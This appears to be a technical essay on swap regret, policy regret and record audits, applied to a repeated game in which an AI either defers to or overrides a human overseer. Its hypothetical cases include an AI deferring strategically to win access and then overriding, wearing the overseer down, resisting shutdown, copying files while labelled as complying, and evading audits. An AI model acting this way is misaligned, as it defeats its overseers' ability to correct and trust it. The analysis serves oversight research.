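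In the correction game without a charge, an AI can wear down the overseer without any swap regret. Suppose it always overrides, and she corrects it in the first 200 of 10,000 rounds before giving up. Deferring throughout would have gained the AI 400 points in those 200 rounds and lost it 9,800 in the rest. Contextual swap regret would include the 400 points if the auditor treated the first 200 rounds as a separate situation, but they average only 0.04 per round over the whole record, and that average shrinks as the record grows. The bound therefore rules out pressure that keeps losing the AI points, but it can miss a short conflict that makes the overseer give up.

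An AI that defers to win trust also has swap regret if overriding would have earned it more at the time. Suppose it could gain 1 point by overriding in each of the first 400 rounds, but it defers, and the overseer then gives it access to a more valuable system. In the next 100 rounds it overrides and gains 20 points each time. By waiting, it gave up 400 points and gained 2,000, but its swap regret is 400, or 0.8 per round. The calculation ignores that the overseer would have refused access if the AI had overridden earlier.

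To remove this regret, the AI would have to override from the first round. It would take the 400 points but never gain the access. Removing the regret therefore prevents the larger abuse because the AI takes each smaller profit as soon as it appears. Whether the overseer is better off depends on how much harm the early overrides do.

Low swap regret also rules out play in which both sides benefit by passing up immediate gains. In the correction game, this excludes the record where the AI always defers and the overseer always lets go. Tests for collusion between pricing algorithms rely on the same effect, because sellers who keep prices high also pass up immediate gains.

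Waiting creates no regret if overriding would not have raised the AI's payoff at the time. An AI may defer for 400 rounds because the overseer is watching closely, then override for 100 rounds once she relaxes. If overriding would have lowered its payoff in the first period and raises it in the second, its swap regret is zero. Its contextual swap regret is also zero, even when the auditor treats the two periods as separate situations.

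### Policy regret: counting the overseer's reaction

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning when the other side reacts to the player. It compares the player's result with an impossible alternative, in which the player takes different actions but the other side still responds to the real ones. They propose policy regret, which compares the player's result with what it would have earned if it had taken the different actions and the other side had reacted to them.

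The correction game shows the difference. A firm overseer corrects in the round after each override and otherwise lets go. A yielding overseer lets go in the round after an override and corrects after the AI has deferred. The table omits the first round and gives policy regret relative to the better of always deferring and always overriding.

| Overseer | Conduct of the AI | AI's average payoff | Average swap regret | Average policy regret |
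|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Always defers | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Firm | Alternates between overriding and deferring | 4.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Yielding | Always defers | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Yielding | Always overrides | 7 | 0 | 0 |

With the firm overseer, the alternating AI overrides when she lets go and defers when she corrects. Each choice is the best reply in its round, so its swap regret is zero. But if it had always deferred, she would have let go every time and its payoff would have averaged 6. Training this AI to reduce policy regret would make it defer more. With the yielding overseer, the same training would teach the AI to override in every round, because resisting her in one round stops her from correcting in the next.

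*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether having no policy regret implies having no external regret. The first row of the table shows that it does not, because an AI that always defers to the firm overseer has no policy regret but an external regret of 1 per round.

Policy regret is also harder to keep low. Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. Their proof uses an opponent who reacts only to the player's first action. Suppose an AI tosses a fair coin to choose its first action from two options, one of which leads the overseer to shut it down permanently. On average, the AI loses half of what it could have earned, and it cannot recover the loss by learning. Its ordinary regret is zero, because no later action makes any difference.

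If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, a simple change to an ordinary learning algorithm is enough to keep policy regret low. The player repeats each chosen action for a block of more than m rounds, then updates the algorithm once with the block's average result. For a fixed list of actions, total policy regret over T rounds then grows no faster than T^(2/3). At that rate, cutting the average regret per round tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times if total regret grows with the square root of T. Arora and colleagues show that the method also works for a policy version of swap regret, in which the opponent reacts to the replaced actions.

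The method raises its own safety problem. With two actions and a million rounds, the recommended block is roughly 50 rounds long, so the AI would test overriding by doing it about 50 times in a row. An auditor also can't calculate policy regret from the record alone, because the record doesn't show how the overseer would have reacted if the AI had acted differently.

### Why a player might abandon low swap regret

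Brown and colleagues ask whether low swap regret is stable when each player chooses its learning algorithm before the first round. A player whose opponent has low swap regret does best by committing to its Stackelberg strategy. Two algorithms with low swap regret are therefore stable only if they lead to a correlated equilibrium in which both players receive their Stackelberg values.

The correction game fails this test. The AI's Stackelberg value is 7. The overseer's is also 7, because the AI defers if she commits to always correcting. No outcome gives both sides 7, since their payoffs never total more than 12. In the equilibrium where each side averages 4.5, either could gain 2.5 per round by committing while the other kept learning. If both committed, the AI would override every correction and both would get 0.

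With the charge of 1.5 per override, only the AI has a reason to give up low swap regret. When both sides have low swap regret, the overseer already gets 7, her maximum, but the AI gets only 2 and could get about 5.83 by committing to overriding at random. So even when low swap regret produces deference, an AI that cares about its long-run payoff and can choose how it learns has a reason to learn differently. Anyone who relies on the guarantee has to make sure that the AI keeps learning in a way that gives it low swap regret.

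Brown and colleagues prove that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium (one in which neither side randomises), at least one player can gain by abandoning low swap regret. The exceptions include some important games, such as zero-sum games, where one side's gain is always the other's loss and low swap regret remains stable. They also find games in which a player facing an opponent with low swap regret can gain, and can never lose, by switching to an algorithm that guarantees only low external regret.

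### Manipulation when each side has private information

The Stackelberg cap assumes that both sides choose from a fixed list of actions and have no private information. In the auction, the buyer knew each item's value and the seller did not. The buyer kept overpaying for items worth 1/2 until the end, although he had already learned to stop at round 800 for items worth 1/4. Following the same rule for both would have saved him 50 points on average. Braverman and colleagues designed an algorithm that also keeps the buyer's regret low relative to the rules he follows for lower values. Against a buyer who uses it, the seller can do no better in the long run than by charging the best fixed price.

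*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) looks for a general condition of this kind for games with private information and games in which players move several times in sequence.

Swap regret has no single obvious definition in such games. Suppose an overseer handles two types of request and corrects half of each. She might be switching between correcting both types and correcting neither, or between correcting only the first type and correcting only the second. The averages are the same, but a swap rule such as "replace correcting both with correcting neither" changes what she does only in the first case.

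Profile swap regret deals with this by taking a minimum over every way to split the average joint play into pairs of strategies, one for each side. For each split, the learner would gain some amount by switching to the best reply within every pair, and profile swap regret is the smallest of these gains. The paper proves that a learner prevents an opponent from earning more than its Stackelberg value in the long run if and only if the learner keeps profile swap regret sublinear.

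Efficient algorithms can keep total profile swap regret within a constant times the square root of T. But calculating this regret exactly from a given record is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. It may therefore be easier to show that an overseer's learning method is safe by examining the method than by measuring regret in her record.

The equivalence also assumes that the learner sees the strategy the opponent used in each round. If the learner sees only what its own strategies would have earned, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that it needs low "polytope swap regret", a stronger condition. A human overseer may see even less, because she usually observes what the AI did in the situation that arose but not what it would have done with different private information.

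## Training an AI to have low swap regret, and what the training costs

A developer can choose a learning algorithm that guarantees an AI's average swap regret will become low, whatever the overseer does. The classical method is to run several copies of a low-external-regret algorithm side by side.

### One learner for each action

Exponential weights is a standard algorithm with low external regret. It gives each action a weight that grows with the action's total payoff, and it chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. If a payoff of 1 doubles the weight and a payoff of 0 leaves it unchanged, an action whose total payoff is 3 points higher than another's is 8 times as likely to be chosen.

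As with forecasting, the random choice is essential. Hartline shows that any method without randomness can have an external regret of half a point per round against an opponent who predicts it. An AI that uses exponential weights therefore sometimes overrides by chance, especially early on.

Blum and Mansour's reduction runs one copy of such an algorithm, or learner, for each action. With the actions comply, ask and override, each round has four steps:

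1. Each learner recommends a probability for every action.
2. The AI combines the recommendations into one set of probabilities, called the stationary distribution.
3. The AI draws its action from that distribution.
4. Each learner receives the payoffs of all three actions, multiplied by the probability that the AI gave to the learner's own action.

Suppose the learners recommend these probabilities:

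| Learner | Comply | Ask | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| For complying | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| For asking | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| For overriding | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The stationary distribution is 0.5 for complying and 0.25 each for asking and overriding. If the AI picks a learner with these probabilities and then follows its recommendation, it complies with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5, which matches the stationary probability of complying. The same holds for the other two actions.

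Now suppose the payoffs in this round are 0.4 for complying, 0 for asking and 0.8 for overriding. The learner for complying receives half of each payoff (0.2, 0 and 0.4), and the other two learners each receive a quarter (0.1, 0 and 0.2). Under their own recommendations, the three learners get 0.22, 0.04 and 0.14. These add up to 0.4, which is also the AI's expected payoff. The stationary distribution ensures that the two always match.

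A learner's external regret is the total payoff the best fixed action would have received minus the total the learner received, both on the same weighted payoffs. The learners' totals add up to the AI's payoff. The best fixed actions' totals add up to what the AI would have received by replacing each of its actions with the best substitute. The AI's swap regret is therefore the sum of the learners' external regrets, and it is low if each of them is low.

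Overriding gave the highest reward in this round, so all three learners will recommend it more often in the next one. If rounds like this continue, the AI will comply less and less while its regret stays low.

Regret matching, the procedure by Hart and Mas-Colell mentioned in the first section, doesn't need separate learners. For each alternative to its last action, the AI calculates how much it would have gained, per round of the record, by choosing the alternative every time it took that action. It switches to an alternative with a probability proportional to that gain, if the gain is positive, and otherwise repeats its last action. In the 300-round record, overriding instead of complying would have gained 0.1 per round. If the constant of proportionality is 0.2, an AI that has just complied overrides next with probability 0.02 and complies again with probability 0.98.

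### How many rounds the guarantee takes

For k actions, n rounds and payoffs from 0 to h, Hartline gives this bound for Blum and Mansour's method with exponential weights:

Average swap regret ≤ 2h × √((k ln k)/n)

He proves a weaker version, with k outside the square root, and explains that the stronger one requires learners that don't need to know the length of the record in advance. The corresponding bound on external regret is 2h × √((ln k)/n). With three actions and h = 1, the two bounds require these numbers of rounds:

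| Target for average regret | Rounds for external regret | Rounds for swap regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 440 | 1,300 |
| 0.01 | 44,000 | 132,000 |
| 0.001 | 4.4 million | 13.2 million |

An AI and a human overseer who played 100 rounds per working day would need more than five years to play 132,000 rounds. The target in the last row is the one calculated earlier for an AI that defers in 2% of rounds. The table gives worst-case figures, so an AI that faces a steady, predictable overseer may reach the same targets much sooner.

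### Overriding in order to learn

The bound assumes that after each round the AI learns the payoff every action would have had. In practice, it may see only the payoff of the action it took. If it has always complied, it has no data on overriding and can't tell whether overriding would have done better. To guarantee low regret, it must sometimes override to learn the payoff.

Hartline describes a simple scheme for estimating the payoff of every action, including those the AI didn't take. The AI picks an action uniformly at random in a small share ε of rounds and follows its learning algorithm in the rest. After each round, it divides the payoff it received by the probability of the action it took, and records the result for that action and 0 for the others. Suppose the AI overrides with probability 0.02 and overriding has a payoff of 0.8. It records 40 for overriding when it overrides and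 0 when it doesn't, so the average is 0.8, the correct payoff. These estimates vary more when an action is rarer, so the scheme uses the random rounds to keep every action's probability at ε/k or higher, where k is the number of actions.

The recommended ε is the cube root of (k ln k)/n. With three actions and a million rounds, this is about 0.015, so the AI picks at random in about 15,000 rounds and tries each action about 5,000 times. Hartline's upper bound on average external regret is then 3hε, or 0.045 for payoffs between 0 and 1. Lowering that bound to 0.01 would take 89 million rounds and about 99,000 forced overrides.

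These numbers apply only to the simple scheme. Hartline cites a sharper analysis, with different exploration rates, that bounds external regret by 2.63h × √((k ln k)/n), so about 228,000 rounds are enough to bring it down to 0.01. He also notes that developers can get low swap regret by combining exploration with the one-learner-per-action method, but this takes longer. According to Dagan and colleagues, the earlier methods for swap regret need a number of rounds that grows roughly with the number of actions when the AI sees every action's payoff, and with the square of the number of actions when it sees only the payoff of the action it took.

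The forced overrides happen whether or not the overseer would have stopped the action. Because the scheme spreads them evenly over the record, they continue long after the AI has learned that overriding loses it points. An AI that never tries overriding has no guarantee of low swap regret, but it may suit the overseer better, since any gains it might be missing would go only to the AI. The analysis ignores lasting effects, such as an override that permanently disables the off switch. Alternatively, the AI could ask a mentor before it tries something new.

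An AI that gets feedback on actions it didn't take doesn't need to be forced to try them. Developers who wrote the payoff function can sometimes work out the payoff an override would have had, or they can run the override in a simulator. The AI will still override sometimes, because exponential weights starts with equal probabilities and changes them slowly. Suppose complying and asking both have a payoff of 0.7 in every round, overriding has a payoff of 0.5, and the AI uses the learning rate that Hartline recommends for a million rounds. It will then override about 1,900 times in the first 20,000 rounds but only about 36 times in the remaining 980,000. If the developers run those first 20,000 rounds in simulation, the AI will override very few times in deployment.

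The simulator must accurately model the payoffs and how the overseer would respond. If the true payoff is 0.60 for deferring and 0.57 for overriding, but the simulator gives overriding a payoff of 0.62, the AI will learn to override almost every time. Its true swap regret will be about 0.03 per round, and more simulated rounds won't reduce it.

### When an action is a whole plan

A round can also be a long task in which the AI makes several decisions in sequence. Its action is then a plan for the whole task. If the plan specifies whether to defer or override in each of ten situations, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible plans.

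*Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (2025) explains that the bound on external regret grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of actions, while the bound on swap regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of actions. For 1,024 plans and a target regret of 0.01, Hartline's formulas give about 277,000 rounds for external regret and 284 million for swap regret.

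In 2023, *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* and a paper by Dagan and colleagues independently presented very similar algorithms that avoid most of this growth. Dagan and colleagues prove that if an algorithm reaches an external regret of e within M rounds, their algorithm reaches a swap regret of at most e + 1/d within M^d rounds. The number of actions matters only through M, so the method can handle some infinite sets of actions.

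However, the exponent makes low targets unattainable. A swap regret of 0.01 requires d to be above 100, and the number of rounds then has hundreds of digits. The new algorithms have an advantage when the target is loose and the set of actions is very large. With 2 to the power 100 plans and a target of 0.5, half the payoff range, the classical bound requires about 10³³ rounds and the new one about 4 × 10¹⁴. The saving also depends on measuring regret by the AI's probabilities. Dagan and colleagues note that if the AI must commit to a concrete action and the overseer can adapt to it, the number of rounds must grow in proportion to the number of actions.

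A better algorithm might have removed the exponent for plans, which have more structure than an arbitrary list of actions. Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games*, proved that this is impossible in general. For a sequential game with m possible endings and a target of e, any algorithm needs at least about

exp(c × min(m^(1/14), e^(−1/6)))

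rounds in the worst case, where c is a constant. The proof holds for algorithms with unlimited computing power. At ordinary sizes the bound is very weak, since e^(−1/6) is only about 2.2 when e is 0.01. The theorem therefore shows that no method is fast for all sequential games as the target shrinks, but it doesn't show that a particular AI needs an impractical number of rounds.

Weaker kinds of regret can still be made low in a practical number of rounds. Daskalakis and colleagues list algorithms that need about m/e² rounds for external regret and m²/e² for regret against "trigger" rules. Under a trigger rule, the player follows its plan until the plan calls for a certain action at a certain decision, then does something else from that point on. One such rule is to follow the plan until it says to accept a shutdown, then resist. An overseer who mainly cares about such departures may not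 need a bound on full swap regret.

### Training networks to follow a signal

These algorithms update explicit tables of weights. With neural networks, developers instead put a measure of regret into the training objective and adjust the network to reduce it. Sampat (2026) compared two such objectives in *Learning Correlated Equilibrium Via Neural Network Regret Minimisation*, a student dissertation from the University of Warwick.

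Two networks played coordination games with two actions each. A mediator privately recommended an action to each network, and both networks saw the payoffs. Sampat first trained them to reduce "personal regret", the external regret of a single round. In three variants of this training, the networks ignored the recommendations completely. One variant made the recommendation more prominent in the input, another forced the network to combine it with the payoffs, and the third used sampled actions. A fourth variant began with games in which following the mediator gave both networks higher payoffs than any Nash equilibrium, and it succeeded in 43% of tests.

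Sampat then switched to "obedience regret", which she also calls swap regret. For each recommendation, it measures how much a player could gain by choosing something else, given what the other network is likely to do. The networks succeeded in a game if both responded to the signal and gave the recommended action the highest probability. In 100 evaluations, each on 100 new games, they succeeded in 79% of games on average, with results between 68% and 90%.

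The result shows less about swap regret than the name suggests. If both networks ignore the signal and always play the same pure Nash equilibrium, neither can gain by any swap, so their actual play has zero swap regret. Obedience regret instead evaluates the recommended action rather than the action the network chose. Sampat's formula for a network's loss includes the other network's play but not the network's own, so the loss can be zero even when the network disobeys. The reported loss was zero from the first checkpoint, after 9,000 of 900,000 steps, although about a fifth of the test games still failed.

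The dissertation suggests that developers can train networks to follow instructions by scoring the instructed action directly. The mediator recommended outcomes that were good for both networks, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if following an instruction, such as a correction, lowered a network's payoff.

### Regret in language models

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, measured the external regret of GPT-4 and several other language models from 2023 and 2024. In each round, they gave the model every action's losses so far and asked it for a set of probabilities for its next choice. They didn't tell it to minimise regret.

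In most tests, total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, and GPT-4 sometimes did better than standard learning algorithms. Many of the tests had only two actions. Swap regret is then at most twice external regret, so those results are also evidence of low swap regret. But average regret could fall slowly. Over 500 rounds of random losses, GPT-4o's total regret grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power 0.85, compared with 0.6 for a standard algorithm. At those rates, ten times as many rounds would lower average regret by about 30% for GPT-4o and 60% for the algorithm.

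GPT-4 did worse against an opponent that adapted to it. After seeing GPT-4's probabilities, Park and colleagues assigned a loss of 10 to the action it favoured and 0 to the other. They couldn't rule out that its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, in which case its average regret would never fall. They also couldn't rule this out for a noisy sequence in which the better action alternated. An overseer who always stops whatever the AI is most likely to do would resemble the adaptive opponent. The algorithms described above guarantee low regret even against such an overseer, whereas good average results in other tests don't guarantee it.

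How the history is presented also affects a model's regret. On one patterned sequence, GPT-4 had far less regret when it saw every past loss than when it saw only totals. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) studies this effect in repeated routing games by varying whether the models see other players' actions and whether they see their own payoffs or regret.

Park and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the good results. Language models learn to predict text, including text about people's decisions. If those people mostly choose what has worked best so far, with some random error, a model that predicts them well will behave like a known low-regret algorithm that adds random noise to past totals. The explanation depends on assumptions about the training data, which the companies haven't published. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) examines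 more generally when training on game transcripts produces a low-regret player.

Developers can also train for low regret directly. Park and colleagues introduced a "regret loss" that needs no examples of correct choices. Small networks trained with it had sublinear regret on both of the sequences that GPT-4 had failed on. In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to full language models by repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own low-regret runs. Both projects used ordinary, external regret. If the payoffs rewarded overriding, fine-tuning on low-regret runs would reinforce it.

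*Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (Park and Ozdaglar, 2026) extends the regret loss to swap regret. The network copies the structure of Blum and Mansour's method, with one attention head (a component that weighs parts of the input) for each action and a final layer that computes the stationary distribution. Park and Ozdaglar prove that the settings that reproduce the method are a stationary point of the loss, where small adjustments bring no immediate improvement, but they don't prove that training reaches those settings.

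They tested the trained network in a 20-round version of rock-paper-scissors. Their main measure was the most a player could gain by replacing one action with another, called internal regret here.

| Player | Gain from replacing one action | Gain from replacing every action |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random play | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Trained network | 0.063 | 0.096 |
| Trained network without rescaling | 0.097 | 0.163 |

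On the main measure, the trained network nearly matched the classical algorithm, which had a gap of 0.062. Its full swap regret was only about 14% lower than that of random play. The figure for random play comes from its external regret, which equals full swap regret when a player's actions carry no information about the other side. Park and Ozdaglar had to triple the learned step size after training to get even this result, because the scale differed between training and play. Without that change, the network had more swap regret than random play.

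The experiment ran for twenty rounds, far fewer than the 132,000 in the theoretical bound, so it can't show how low the network's regret would eventually become. The network also saw the payoff of every action in each round. Park and Ozdaglar leave language models and partial feedback to future work.

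## Auditing a system's record for swap regret

An overseer who did not train an AI can't rely on a guarantee about how it learns, but she can estimate its swap regret from the record. Researchers have developed this kind of audit furthest for pricing algorithms, to find out whether sellers are colluding to keep prices above the competitive level. Adapted to correction, the audit has six steps:

1. Log each round, including the AI's action, its payoff and the probability it gave to every available action.
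2. Fix the list of actions and situations before looking at any payoffs.
3. State which payoff function the audit attributes to the AI.
4. Estimate what the actions that the AI did not take would have paid.
5. Compute swap regret with a confidence interval.
6. Compare the upper end of the interval with a threshold set in advance.

For contextual swap regret, the auditor carries out step 5 separately for each situation and adds the results.

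### Regret tests for pricing algorithms

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes that a regulator should treat a seller as competitive if its average swap regret goes to zero. In each round, the seller posts a price and earns that price minus its cost on each unit sold. In the paper's example, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and the competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Their combined profit would be higher at 0.60 and 0.66. But at those prices each seller could earn more by lowering its price, and a seller that repeatedly fails to do so accumulates swap regret.

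External regret can miss the collusion. Suppose the first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same price as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so it has no external regret. It does have swap regret, because it would have earned more by charging 0.60 every time it charged 0.66. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that even without private information, one seller can lead another into high prices while neither has any external regret in the long run.

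For each round, the test requires the price, the quantity sold and the probabilities from which the seller's algorithm drew the price, but not the rival's prices or the algorithm's code. An auditor who sets a target regret of r passes the seller if the estimated regret plus a margin of error is at most 2r. With enough rounds, a seller with regret of at most r will very probably pass, and one with regret of 2r or more will very probably fail.

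A seller can fail the audit without colluding if its algorithm is bad at finding profitable prices or the record contains too little information. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain and sellers can adapt them to collect the necessary data.

How much an auditor can check depends on access. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) contrasts an authority that has the full code, training data and price histories with one that has only part of the price history. It treats the choice between these levels of access as a matter of regulation, since firms want to keep their methods confidential. An AI's developer is usually close to the first position, and an outside auditor may be close to the second.

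### Estimating the payoffs of untaken actions

For step 4, the auditor can use inverse-probability weighting, the method from the previous section that divides each observed payoff by the probability of the action taken and records 0 for the other actions. The auditor doesn't have to ask the overseer what they would have done in other circumstances, because the rounds in which the AI took an action show how the overseer responded to it.

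Let p_t(i) be the probability that the AI gave to action i in round t, and let û_t(i) be the estimated payoff of that action. The estimated gain per round from replacing i with j is

R(i to j) = (1/T) × the sum, over all rounds t, of p_t(i) × (û_t(j) − û_t(i))

Average swap regret is the sum over i of the largest R(i to j) over all j, as in the exact calculation.

The estimate is unbiased, but it can be very imprecise for rare actions. Suppose an AI overrides with probability 0.001 in every round and overriding always has a payoff of 0.5. The auditor records 0.5/0.001 = 500 in each round where the AI overrides and 0 in every other round. The recorded values have the correct expected value, 0.5, but their variance is 0.001 × 500² − 0.5² = 249.75. Over 10,000 rounds, the standard error is √(249.75/10,000), or about 0.16. The AI is expected to override ten times, and if it overrides only seven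 times, the estimate is 0.35.

Suppose deferring reliably gives the AI a payoff of 0.45, so overriding would gain it 0.05 per round. After 10,000 rounds, a 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from roughly −0.26 to 0.36, so the auditor can't tell whether overriding has the higher payoff. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 2.5 million rounds and narrows the interval to 0.03 to 0.07.

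| Probability of overriding | Rounds for a standard error of 0.01 | Expected number of overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.5 million | 2,500 |
| 0.01 | 248,000 | 2,480 |
| 0.1 | 22,500 | 2,250 |

The auditor needs more than 2,000 overrides in each case. A plain average of the payoffs from overriding would be exact here, because they never vary. In a real record the payoffs would differ, and the AI may override mainly when the payoff is high. Weighting by the probabilities corrects for that selection but makes the estimate less precise.

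Hartline and colleagues give a general formula for the number of rounds:

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (kh/r)² × (1/p + 1)²

Here k is the number of actions, h is the highest price (for an AI, we can use the highest payoff), p is the smallest probability the AI gives to any action, and α is the chance of a wrong verdict. With three actions, payoffs from 0 to 1, α = 0.05 and r = 0.1, the formula gives 4.7 million rounds if p = 0.05 and about 11 billion if p = 0.001. The margin of error after the number of rounds the formula gives is r, but the proof requires r/2, so a cautious auditor would collect four times as many rounds.

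These numbers are so large partly because the formula must cover every possible pattern of payoffs. The numbers grow with the square of 1/p, whereas the variance in the example grows only with 1/p. An auditor who calculates an interval from the observed variance may therefore need far fewer rounds, but that interval is unreliable if it is based on only a handful of overrides.

### Records with missing information

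If an AI never overrides, its record contains no evidence of how well overriding would have turned out. The 2025 audit handles such gaps by assuming the highest regret the data allow, which Hartline and colleagues call pessimistic regret. They prove that any method that reliably avoids understating regret must give an estimate at least this high.

For a seller, the assumption can be fairly mild. Raising a price never increases sales, so an untried price would have sold at most as much as the next lower price that the seller did try. An AI's actions have no such order. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and an AI always defers for a payoff of 0.6, overriding might have yielded 1 each time, so the AI's pessimistic regret is 0.4 per round, however long the record is. If the developers can show from the payoff function that overriding could have yielded at most 0.65, the regret falls to 0.05 per round.

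The 2024 audit instead requires the seller to try every price. The seller can do this by adding random choices to an existing algorithm. An AI with three actions, each with a minimum probability of 0.01, would choose at random in 3% of rounds. That would add about 1,000 overrides per 100,000 rounds, so an overseer may reasonably prefer a less precise audit.

The record may also lack the probabilities themselves, because a language model that reasons in writing before it acts doesn't output its probability of overriding. An auditor can estimate that probability by rerunning the model many times from the same point and counting the overrides. If the true probability is 0.001, estimating it for a single round with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100,000 reruns.

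Hartline and colleagues suggest estimating a seller's probabilities from the frequency of each price over a window of rounds, which works if the algorithm changes its probabilities slowly. An AI's probability of overriding may jump from one task to the next, so an auditor would have to group similar tasks and then check that the probabilities are stable within each group.

### Which payoff the audit should use

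A regulator knows that a seller wants profit, and it can observe the seller's prices and sales. The main unknown is the seller's cost. The collusion audit therefore calculates regret for every cost in a plausible range and uses the lowest result, which gives the seller the benefit of the doubt.

Even this limited uncertainty can hide collusion. Hartline and colleagues simulated two sellers that used Q-learning, a common trial-and-error method, over a million rounds. In most runs, the sellers settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable equilibrium at 0.50 and 0.55. At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012. At an assumed cost of 0.3, it was about 0.003, because high prices make sense for a seller with high costs. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit if the regulator knew its cost, but pass if the regulator considered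 0.3 plausible.

The problem is much worse for an AI. Its developers know which payoffs they used in training, but the trained system may pursue something else. If an auditor calculated regret under every possible payoff function and kept the lowest result, every record would pass, because an AI that receives the same payoff for every action has no regret. As *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) notes, many reward functions can fit the same behaviour even with only one agent.

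The auditor should therefore list a few plausible payoff functions in advance and report the regret under each. In the first section's record of 100 rounds, an AI that always acted at once had a swap regret of 0 if its payoff counted completed actions and 150 if its payoff was the overseer's gain. Reporting only the lower number would hide the harm to the overseer.

### Inferring payoffs from play

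Observed play can still narrow the possibilities if the auditor knows the general form of the payoff. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) develops a method for online advertising auctions, in which each advertiser has a private value v for a click. The method assumes only that bidders learn well enough to have low external regret, whereas earlier methods assumed that they had reached an equilibrium.

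For each alternative bid, the analyst calculates how many more clicks the advertiser would have received on average (ΔP) and how much more it would have paid (ΔC). If the advertiser's average regret is at most e, then every alternative must satisfy

v × ΔP ≤ ΔC + e

Nekipelov and colleagues call the pairs of v and e that satisfy all these inequalities the rationalizable set. For each level of regret, the set contains a single range of values, which widens as the permitted regret increases. Hartline explains that the same approach works for swap regret, and for records that show only the payoffs of the actions taken, provided that the player explores enough and the analyst knows the probabilities with which it chose its actions.

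Nekipelov and colleagues inferred from Microsoft's search advertising data that typical advertisers bid well below their values, commonly by as much as 40%. Each advertiser had almost no regret on some listings but clearly positive regret on a large share of them, which suggests that the advertisers were still learning how to bid on those listings.

In a hypothetical record of 1,000 rounds, an AI values each completed action at v and is penalized 1 for each override, which always completes the action. It defers in 800 rounds, and the overseer stops the action in 200 of those. It overrides in the remaining 200 rounds, and she would have stopped the action in 150 of them. Overriding in the 800 rounds where it deferred would have changed its total payoff by 200v − 800, and deferring in the 200 rounds where it overrode would have changed it by 200 − 150v.

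| Average swap regret permitted | Values of v consistent with the record |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 to 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 to 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 0 to 5 |

If the AI has no swap regret, v is at most 4. In the rounds where it overrode, the action always went ahead, whereas deferring would have completed it only 25% of the time. Overriding was therefore worth at most 0.75 × 4 = 3 more per round than deferring, before subtracting the charge. If the overseer raised the charge to 3 and her behaviour otherwise stayed the same, deferring would be at least as good as overriding for every value of v in the first row. If the AI's average regret could be as high as 0.2, she would need a charge of 3.75, and she couldn't even tell from the record that the AI cares about completing its actions, because v could be 0.

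Nekipelov and colleagues point out that in general games, the set can have an arbitrary shape and be hard to estimate. Some analysts choose a single value from the set. For each bidder in its experiment, *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) tries every value from 1 to 60 and keeps the one with the least regret. An auditor who chooses a value this way can't then use it to test whether regret is low, because she chose it to minimize regret.

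The overseer can learn more by changing the payoffs and watching how the AI responds. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) studies whether a principal can discover players' payoffs by paying them when they use any no-regret learning algorithm. In the invented record, suppose the overseer gradually raises a payment for deferring, and the AI stops overriding once the payment exceeds 0.5. Then 0.75v − 1 = 0.5, so v is 2. This inference assumes that the AI values the payment as intended and isn't holding out for a larger one.

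### What a pass means for an AI

A regulator wants sellers to undercut one another whenever it is profitable, because this brings prices down. An AI that overrides its overseer whenever doing so benefits it will pass the same test, even though the overseer doesn't generally want this behavior.

Suppose a human corrects each of two AIs 1,000 times in 10,000 rounds, and resisting a correction would always gain the AI 0.4 more than complying. The first AI always complies, so its swap regret is 400, or 0.04 per round. The second always resists and has no swap regret. If neither has any regret in the other 9,000 rounds and the auditor sets r at 0.01, then given enough data, the AI that complies should fail the audit and the one that resists should pass.

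The auditor should therefore report how often the AI overrode, what it could have gained by overriding where it deferred, and what it could have gained by deferring where it overrode. If deferring always gives the AI more utility by a known margin, a pass also limits how often it can override, as shown earlier.

The two aims also conflict when the other side reacts to what a player does. Hartline and colleagues see algorithms with low policy regret as a problem in pricing, because they can lead sellers to give up profit in each round to keep prices high. An AI that always defers because a firm overseer would punish an override has no policy regret, but it would fail their audit for passing up the immediate gain from overriding.

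### When the record itself misleads

Coarse labels can hide regret, as in the 300-round record, where combining "comply" and "ask" reduced swap regret from 30 to zero. In pricing, an auditor can allow for coarse labels by adding the largest gap between neighbouring prices to the regret estimate. No comparable correction exists for an AI's actions, because two outputs labelled "complied" could have very different payoffs. One might carry out a shutdown, while the other first copies files to another machine.

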